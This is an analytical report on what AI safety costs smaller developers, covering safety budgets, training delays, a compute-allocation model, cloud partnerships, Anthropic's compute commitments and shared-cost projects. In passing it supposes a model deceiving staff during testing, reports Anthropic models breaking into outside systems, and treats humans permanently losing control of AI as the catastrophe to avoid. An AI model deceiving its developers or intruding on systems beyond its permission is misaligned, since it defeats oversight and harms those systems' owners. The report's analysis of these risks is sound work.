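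The result for small developers depends heavily on the $20 million in fixed costs. If fixed costs were $5 million, the developer with $100 million would spend 10% of its budget on safety. If they were $50 million, it would spend 55%, and would presumably give up on either safety or large models. For the biggest companies, the 5% matters more than the fixed costs.

A high share also doesn't mean a lot of safety work. The developer that spends a quarter of its $100 million on safety spends $25 million, while the one that spends 5.3% spends $370 million. Holding both to one percentage would be a mistake. Gan cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use, but a third of a very small budget might still not pay for a competent testing team.

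### Which fixed costs shrink when the model is weaker?

The formula charges every developer the same $20 million, which is probably too much for one whose models are well behind.

Evaluations would shrink the most. A developer can start with cheap screening tests, and if the model fails the early steps of planning a cyberattack, there is little point in paying experts for weeks of harder trials. It can also spend less on red-teaming the safeguards against an ability that the model doesn't have. Weight security gets cheaper too if better models are free to download, since a thief has little reason to steal a worse one. And a developer that plans to publish its weights needs to protect them only until the release, unless the law requires more. (It then gives up most monitoring of use, which saves money but removes a safeguard.)

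The cost of alignment training shrinks less for weaker models, because customers still want them to follow instructions and refuse obviously harmful requests. Legal costs may not shrink at all, because a company that trains a model above the European compute threshold has the full set of duties even if the model uses that compute inefficiently and nobody considers it dangerous.

If all this cut the fixed cost from $20 million to $8 million, the developer with a $100 million compute budget would spend the equivalent of 13% of that budget on safety instead of 25%. If its models then caught up enough to do real damage, the fixed cost would return to $20 million, and the company would need a compute budget of $250 million to keep the share at 13%.

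A smaller developer can therefore postpone some fixed costs. This helps because by the time it reaches a dangerous level of capability, other people may have written the tests and found the common weaknesses, and it may be able to buy or borrow their work. But the costs come due just when the company is trying to pay for a bigger training run.

### What a delay costs

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks and longer if the safety and security work isn't ready. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time primarily to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

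Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Taken at face value, that estimate means a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay did in 2025.

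Safety work can also delay releases and further development. Anthropic has postponed some releases because its safeguards weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

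Anthropic could afford all this. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been frightened, though share prices can rise for other reasons. Anthropic's own past is more relevant to smaller developers. At an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic survived them, but that isn't strong evidence that small companies can survive such a delay, because we are less likely to hear from those that waited and failed.

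A delay costs a smaller developer mostly sales and cash. Suppose its model would sell well for nine months before a rival released a better one at the same price. If the rival's release date stays the same, a six-week delay shortens that period by about 15%. Meanwhile the company still pays its staff and often its cloud supplier, because many compute contracts charge for capacity even when it goes unused. At MiniMax's spending rate in the year to September 2025, six weeks of R&D compute cost about $16 million.

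During a delay, a developer can still use its chips for experiments, safety tests or serving customers, but a developer with few customers has fewer good uses for them.

Competition makes waiting harder. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure on the leading laboratories to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper. Some smaller developers make these models, and they have a chance to win customers when a leading laboratory delays. They lose that chance if they delay at the same time.

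### Should customers or research give up the compute?

Compute for extra safety work has to come from other uses. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to find out whether a frontier laboratory should take it from serving customers or from research on more capable models.

The model covers a period of very fast progress, from AI that can take over coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator chooses new shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, in which humans permanently lose control of AI. The regulator must keep the loss of service to customers within a set limit and can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

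The pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it gets, so halving research's share cuts the pace to 71% of what it was. The laboratory then finishes in 22.1 months, which is only 4.1 months late because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. Safety research has diminishing returns too. If $s$ is safety's share of compute, the speed of learning relative to the original 5% share is

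$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what the laboratory learns from studying models already in use. Doubling the share of compute dedicated to safety from 5% to 10% makes learning about 21% faster.

What the laboratory learns adds up to a stock of safety knowledge, $S$, which reduces the risk of catastrophe per month:

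$$\text{risk} = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is the level of capability and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it rises. The term $h$ is the danger of having a model of that level around for a month, and $k$ is the danger of each step up in capability, however quickly the laboratory takes it.

A laboratory that takes compute for safety work from its customers still reaches each level of capability on the original date. Taking it from capabilities research delays each level, so the laboratory knows more about safety when it gets there, but it also spends more months with each dangerous model. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research ends.

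Gan compares taking compute for safety from research with taking it from customers, by how much risk each removes per unit of lost customer service. The comparison assumes a laboratory that has already raised safety's share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers. Taking the next bit from research removes 25% more risk than taking it from customers, but it also delays the point at which research frees its chips. If customers can use all of those chips, they lose a lot of service to the delay. Taking compute from research then removes 0.062 of risk per unit of lost service, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers, so it should come from customers. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, the figure for research rises to 0.111, and research should give up compute too. The two options break even when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the research is finished.

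That threshold varies. Research becomes the better source if the regulator will accept a larger loss of service, because each further cut hurts customers more, or if research already takes more than 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing its capability research.

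At the standard budget, the timing of safety work matters more than where its compute comes from. If the laboratory keeps research at 50% and takes compute for safety from customers at a constant rate, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If it does much more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51%, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. Letting the regulator cut research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

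These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the shape of the risk functions. Starting from 25% instead, the best timing brings the figure down to 14%. In the model, there is one laboratory and no rival that reacts to what it does, the laboratory's compute grows at the same rate whatever it earns, and the danger ends when the research is finished. The model's regulator can also tell safety research from capability research, which is often hard in practice.

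### A developer with few customers

Gan's answer for Anthropic probably applies even more to a developer that uses nearly all its compute for research, since there is little to take from customers. In the model, the value of service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so taking one more percentage point of compute from customers reduces that value about twice as much when they have 10% as when they have 45%, other things being equal. Cutting research compute also causes less delay in the model when research has a large share.

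The delay would be longer for a developer whose compute grows more slowly. MiniMax's R&D expenses grew about 2.4-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling roughly every nine and a half months. If compute grew at that rate, halving the research share would add about five months, instead of 4.1, to the same 18 months at full speed.

Two parts of the model fit a smaller developer badly. The first is the benefit of finishing sooner. A company nine months behind the leaders doesn't decide when the most capable AI arrives, and its customers can often switch to another company while they wait. Society therefore loses less when the company slows its research, but the company doesn't, because it may run out of money before it finishes. The laboratory in Gan's model has no profits to protect, so the model leaves out this risk.

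The other is the assumption that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute and not the amount. This is a simplification for a single laboratory, but it can't be right across companies, because a developer putting 5% of $141 million into safety would then learn as fast as one putting in 5% of $7 billion. When Gan also tries making the amount count, the full-speed probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 59%, simply because the laboratory's growing compute supports more safety research. A smaller developer would get much less of that benefit from its own compute, whichever budget it came from.

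## What does a compute partnership buy, and what does it commit a developer to?

A developer that can't afford frontier training can form a compute partnership, in which a cloud or chip company provides computing power and usually invests in the developer as well. Anthropic, founded as a small laboratory focused on safety, reached the frontier this way. It argues that it has to be at the frontier to study the most dangerous models and to influence how other companies behave. Its compute bill grew about seventeenfold between 2023 and 2025. Amazon and Google, both major investors, sold it much of that compute.

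### How the money goes round

Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory separately contracts to spend $1 billion on that company's cloud over five years. By the end, the cloud company has received the full $1 billion back as revenue. If providing the service cost it $600 million, it has in effect paid $600 million for shares priced at $1 billion. The laboratory gets its compute, but it can't spend that money on salaries or another supplier's chips.

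The best public evidence on real contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator. The FTC used its legal powers to get internal documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff blacked out many details before publication, and the documents end in September 2024.

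FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that promises to spend money with it. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment tied to the second half of the investment. One cloud company said in an internal document that it would lose little if its partner ran out of money, since it could sell the computing capacity to someone else or use it itself.

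The compute can come in several forms. Credits are prepaid balances for cloud services, which the developer can spend only with the company that issued them. Reserved capacity is a block of chips that the supplier keeps for one customer, which matters for training because a large run needs thousands of chips at once for weeks. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the developer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the chips.

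A developer that makes a long commitment usually pays less per hour of compute. FTC staff found that some partners got significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones, and Google was already advertising about 56% off some GPU services for a three-year commitment. The staff didn't study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so they couldn't tell how unusual the partners' prices were.

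### What the supplier gets in return

Besides shares and sales, the supplier often gets the right to resell the developer's models through its own cloud, with the two companies sharing the revenue. It may also get exclusivity. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, so OpenAI couldn't simply add another supplier when it needed more chips.

A related contract term, parity, prevents the developer from treating its own customers better than the partner's. In at least one of the partnerships, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud. This could hinder a cautious release, because a developer that wanted to try a risky model on a few of its own customers first would need an exception in the contract.

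Several partnerships also gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Companies also placed employees in each other's teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

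These rights weaken a developer's control over its own safety decisions. If its staff decide that a model is too dangerous to sell, a partner with a copy and the right to sell it may disagree and sell it anyway. A developer that wants the final decision on release has to negotiate for it at the start of the partnership, when it needs the money most.

Cloud companies often have less formal control over developers than the other terms of their partnerships would suggest. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, and gave it up in 2024. But FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and that one company checked its partner's revenue every week.

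Leaving a partner is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving in December 2020. Switching to another type of chip also means rewriting software, because the standard programming tools for Nvidia's chips don't work on Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one supplier by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A much smaller developer would struggle to pay engineers to keep its software running on four kinds of chips.

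### Anthropic's income and compute bill

Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, on October 26, 2026. The table combines first-half figures from Tom's Hardware with third-quarter revenue from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Full-year 2025 revenue comes from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi. The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total of $18.8 billion minus the first-half figure.

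| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Share of compute for training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% | at least 51% |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion | 159% | |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | 55% | at least 66% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $9.9 billion | 58% | |

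The research share rose even though sales grew fourteenfold. Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left Anthropic with about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. The company buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so revenue can rise much faster than the compute bill when sales grow faster than expected. If sales fall short, the same contracts leave it paying for chips it doesn't need.

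Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Most of its reported $104 billion net loss for the nine months was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that convert into shares. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent little of its investors' money.

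### Which contracts can Anthropic leave?

Tom's Hardware lists the main compute deals in the October prospectus, with the conditions for ending each one.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on lease | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google and other TPU providers | More TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
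| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Cloud services, including its Trainium chips | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | Only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
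| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | Only after a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure a building in time |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | over $20 billion | from 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay, so if it spends less than the minimum, it owes the difference. The SpaceXAI deal is much more flexible, but SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice, and it might want the chips back to train its own frontier models.

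Anthropic acknowledged a similar conflict of interest in its confidential draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in September. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that the company listed Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors all at once, and said their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

### Why the published totals differ

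The $518 billion figure comes from that confidential draft and covers six suppliers. CNA lists $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD, which add up to $518.2 billion. Without SpaceXAI and AMD, the total is $413.7 billion, or 80% of the full amount, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

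The larger figure of $807 billion is an outside tally of the public prospectus. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) attributes it to The New York Times, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) to MarketWatch. Tom's Hardware got a range of $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up the deals in the table above. The top of that range is $289 billion higher than the September figure:

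- $150 billion is for the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, at the upper end of the estimate.
- $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda, which weren't among the six suppliers.
- $36 billion is for a larger SpaceXAI deal.
- $17 billion is for higher minimums at Microsoft and Google.

The $807 billion therefore combines firm minimums with upper limits and estimates, so Anthropic could end up paying much less. Its four contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total about $431 billion, are the hardest to get out of.

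Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in November, after leaving the total blank in October, and raised it to $900.9 billion in an amendment on November 10, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The commitments run as far as 2045, and almost all are for compute and infrastructure. The near-term figure is more useful for judging whether the company can pay. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, compared with about $68 billion in annual revenue if its third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four.

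### Who lends a developer this much?

Suppliers sometimes take on part of the lenders' risk. On October 26, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, up to about $43 billion. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion.

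Under an earlier deal, Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price, which costs existing shareholders more.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven are chip or cloud companies that benefit when Anthropic buys more compute, so some of this money will presumably return to them as Anthropic's spending on compute, as happened with Google's and Amazon's investments. At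 the offer price, Amazon and Google each held shares worth more than $100 billion, The Tech Portal reports. A supplier that invests early in a successful developer can therefore make far more from the shares than from the cloud contract.

The founders kept control after the listing. Their special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. A supplier that disliked a safety delay couldn't outvote the founders, but the company would still have to pay it.

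### Do fixed payments make it harder to pause?

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its newest model is deceiving staff. The safe choice is to withhold the model until they understand why. But the developer must keep paying its take-or-pay bill during the delay, and if it can't cover that from savings or older products, it has a strong reason to decide that the tests were a false alarm.

The strength of that reason depends on what the company has to stop. Delaying the start of training costs the least, because the chips can do other work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could sell at least some of the spare computing time. Holding back a finished model costs more, since customers may go to a rival with a better one. Withdrawing a model that customers already use costs the most. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half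 of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and most of them could leave quickly.

A six-week delay before a final training run would cost Anthropic roughly $500 million, but only if the chips for that run stood idle. Its annual compute bill of $70.7 billion comes to about $8 billion over six weeks. At least two-thirds of its compute has recently gone to research, training and internal use, and the $500 million figure assumes that a final training run takes a tenth of that share, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI. Anthropic has over $130 billion in cash, so it could tolerate the loss.

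Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026. It withheld its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei later wrote had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. After its models broke into outside systems, it suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training. In November it postponed the next model's pre-training until January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called such setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

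Anthropic took on most of its commitments during the same year. Its minimum purchases, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by June. In the following months, it added about $245 billion of new minimums, including leases. So some delays are still possible under large commitments, at least for a company with this much cash.

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, doubts that the pre-training delay shows much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when the work restarts. Anthropic also kept releasing products while it talked about slowing down, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the listing. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed some work, because the company had already described a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

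That reading seems fair, but it leaves the harder question open, because it was easy to be patient in 2026. Revenue was growing very fast, and most of the payments hadn't begun.

Anthropic's finances look tighter in the coming years. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of its largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity, about one and a half times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contract, which accounts for about $37 billion of this, would still leave $66 billion a year, nearly all of that revenue, with little left for staff or other suppliers. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that growth depends on releasing more capable models. A year-long pause could also cause it to miss the revenue conditions in the Broadcom deal, which would make its financing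 more expensive just as its income fell.

Anthropic acknowledges this tension in its risk factors, the part of a prospectus that warns investors what could go wrong. It says safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, so stricter enforcement would also cost it revenue.

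As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down much unless the whole industry does, and it tells investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. The November delay is some evidence against him, since Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else, but it lasted only six weeks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), he quotes Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and responds that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

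Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to KTVU. He doesn't claim that Anthropic could pause indefinitely. The founders have the votes to stop, but it is less clear whether the company could survive stopping, and every new non-cancellable contract makes survival harder.

### What a pause does to a smaller budget

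For a smaller developer, the danger is running out of cash. If $K$ is its cash, and $F$, $W$ and $R$ are its monthly compute bill, other costs and revenue, then it can last for

$$\text{months left} = \frac{K}{F + W - R}$$

Suppose the hypothetical developer with $80 million in annual revenue has $150 million in cash and $48 million a year in other costs. It can sign a take-or-pay contract for $200 million a year, or rent the same chips on short notice for, say, 50% more. Then it stops training for safety reasons and needs only half the chips.

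| Contract | Months of cash with normal use | Months of cash with half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Short-term rental | 6.7 | 15.3 |

The take-or-pay contract is clearly better as long as nothing goes wrong, but under it the developer saves no money by stopping. The developer must also raise more money from investors within those months, which usually takes a new model.

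A developer could ask for terms that make a pause cheaper, such as the right to sublet unused chips, postpone payments, or cancel on notice. The SpaceXAI contract shows that some suppliers accept short notice. But Anthropic had far more bargaining power than a small company would, and suppliers will charge for terms that make their income less certain.

### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has tried to avoid commercial pressure by planning to sell nothing until it has built a safe AI far more capable than people. Nvidia has reportedly invested $5 billion in it. The laboratory's compute is reportedly set to rise tenfold within a year, and it is moving away from Google's chips.

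At $2 per chip-hour, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 H100-generation chips for a year, or about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. Over three years, it would rent about 95,000. That is a lot of compute for a company with no customers, but the company would lose access to it when the rental ended.

Nvidia's reasons probably resemble those in the FTC documents, where at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. If Safe Superintelligence spends the investment on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia gets much of its money back and takes a customer from Google. The laboratory has to rewrite software for the new chips, which takes time away from research.

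Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it can delay a model without losing sales or missing a release date. But it also has no income during the delay. It depends entirely on investors who believe that the work is going well, and they have no sales figures to judge by. The terms of its compute contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much it would still owe if it stopped training.

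### When the partner ends up with the team

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi and was backed by Microsoft and Nvidia, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it made a deal with Microsoft under which its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI and most of its staff moved with him. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection continued as a company, but the people who had been trying to build frontier models there now did that work at Microsoft.

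FTC staff mention two similar deals from the same year. The head of Adept joined Amazon in June, and the head of Character.ai joined Google in August. The staff also found that at least some of the companies they studied thought a cloud company might acquire its AI partner.

A small laboratory can therefore lose its independence without anyone formally buying it. Its promises about testing or release bind only the laboratory itself, so researchers who leave for a larger company have to work under that company's rules, which may be better or worse. Even if they are better, a laboratory founded to show that a careful company could compete would no longer be showing that.

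### Could a new developer do the same?

Anthropic began when frontier training cost much less. Its total compute bill for 2023 was about ten times the amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run. If the trend in costs continues, the most expensive training run will cost $1 billion to $5 billion by the start of 2027. The $5 billion that Nvidia has reportedly invested in Safe Superintelligence would pay for one to five such runs, leaving nothing for experiments.

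The commitments have grown even faster. In September 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $800 million a year. It owes its suppliers $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, which is 88 times that annual amount.

Spare compute was already hard to find in 2023. One cloud company wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips in bursts and couldn't sign long contracts. A developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers without an existing contract or payment in advance. Since then, the largest buyers have reserved capacity years ahead. Anthropic, for example, has arranged TPU deliveries up to 2031 and taken much of the capacity that smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda are building. SpaceXAI's spare chips also went to Anthropic, for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.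 If either side cancels that contract in 2027, many chips will become available, but only another very large company could rent them all.

A newcomer's best chance of a partnership is probably with a chip company that wants to win customers from a rival. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with chips, and Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence looks similar. These companies can afford to support another laboratory, but they are likely to choose very few, and both of these laboratories had founders who were already famous in the field. A chip company is also much less likely to guarantee $43 billion of debt for a developer with no sales.

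The other possibility is that demand falls. Investors had become more sceptical about AI spending in the weeks before Anthropic's listing, The Korea Times reports. If some large buyers couldn't pay, their suppliers would have chips to resell, and a small developer with cash could get them cheaply. Nvidia's chips would be the easiest to resell, since fewer developers have software for Google's. But a newcomer would then have to raise money when investors were least willing to provide it.

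## Can the cost be shared between companies, funders and states?

A developer that can't attract a very large investor can try to share costs with others. Training is a good cost to share because it stays the same however many people use the model. Four partners with $250 million each could pay for a $1 billion run that none of them could afford alone. Partners can share some safety costs too. Under the illustrative safety budget of $20 million a year plus 5% of compute spending, two separate developers with $100 million of compute each would pay a total of $50 million, while a merged developer with the same total compute would pay $30 million.

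So far, shared projects have produced models well below the frontier. Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025 and one of the larger models from such projects, took about 6×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released the same year, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eighty times as much.

### A merger with a retailer's money

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced in April 2026 that it planned to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. The two companies signed an agreement in September but still needed regulators' approval, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. The combined company would keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and be worth around $20 billion, ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose* reports.

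Much of the new money and compute comes from Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the group commits €500 million (about $600 million) in financing and offers its cloud service, STACKIT, as the technical base. Schwarz is also spending €11 billion to €13 billion on a German data-centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips, though Cohere would presumably share the chips with other customers.

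If Cohere spent all $600 million on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would have about 34,000 for a year, or 2% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Cohere was close to a funding round of $2 billion to $3 billion. Anthropic spends the higher figure on compute in about six weeks.

The merger also does little to reduce duplicated training, because Aleph Alpha had already given up developing frontier models. Aleph Alpha had less than €1 million in revenue in 2023, while Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025. One of Soltys's sources described the deal as effectively a purchase by Cohere. Cohere mostly gains researchers, customers in the German government, and Schwarz's backing.

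A merger does settle who makes the decisions. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, will run the combined company, and people from Aleph Alpha will head operations and research. Cohere (2026) also promises "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Digital sovereignty means that customers control where their AI runs and which country's laws apply to it, which is separate from whether the AI is dangerous. The deal was still awaiting approval in September, so there was no model from the combined company to judge it by.

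### A coalition around one supplier

In March 2026, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight smaller companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia and Mistral, a French developer, would build a base model together on Nvidia's cloud. The other members would help with post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, would supply test data and requirements from real programming work, and Black Forest Labs would contribute its experience with images.

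The members therefore share data and expertise much more than they share the compute bill. Nvidia can afford to be generous because companies that adopt open models need chips to run them. It also has the most control, since the shared model will become the basis of Nemotron 4, its own family of models. The first of these, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027, about a year after the launch. Nvidia claims it will be the most efficient model in its class, but outsiders can't check this until it is released.

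This could still save a smaller developer a lot of money, because the developer gets a base model without paying for the final training run or the experiments behind it. But Nvidia plans to release the model openly, so everyone else will get it too, and a member can compete only on what it adds. If Nvidia loses interest, none of the other members is likely to have the compute to continue alone.

### What public supercomputers can train

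Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the country's national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger version learned from 15 trillion tokens of text on Alps, a public supercomputer. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training compute was

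$$6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) \approx 6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is a bit under two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the Swiss team avoided the law's heaviest duties. The run would have cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of peak speed, the assumptions used earlier for the hypothetical developer.

Jupiter, a larger public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*). On the same assumptions, the whole machine could do about 5×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or seven times the compute used to train Apertus. But public supercomputers also serve climate scientists, physicists and chemists, who are unlikely to all accept a three-month wait while a language model is trained.

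The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers time on federal and company-contributed computers. Because it divides that time among many projects, it is better suited to experiments than to a single large training run.

### How Ai2 lost its frontier team

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Its best-known models are called Olmo. Most open-weight developers publish only the finished parameters, but Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and the intermediate versions saved during training, an approach it calls "fully open". Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, describes a release that lets researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Ai2 reports that outside researchers have used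 this access to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge.

The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run cost about $2.5 million, so the model was small by the standards of the leading laboratories.

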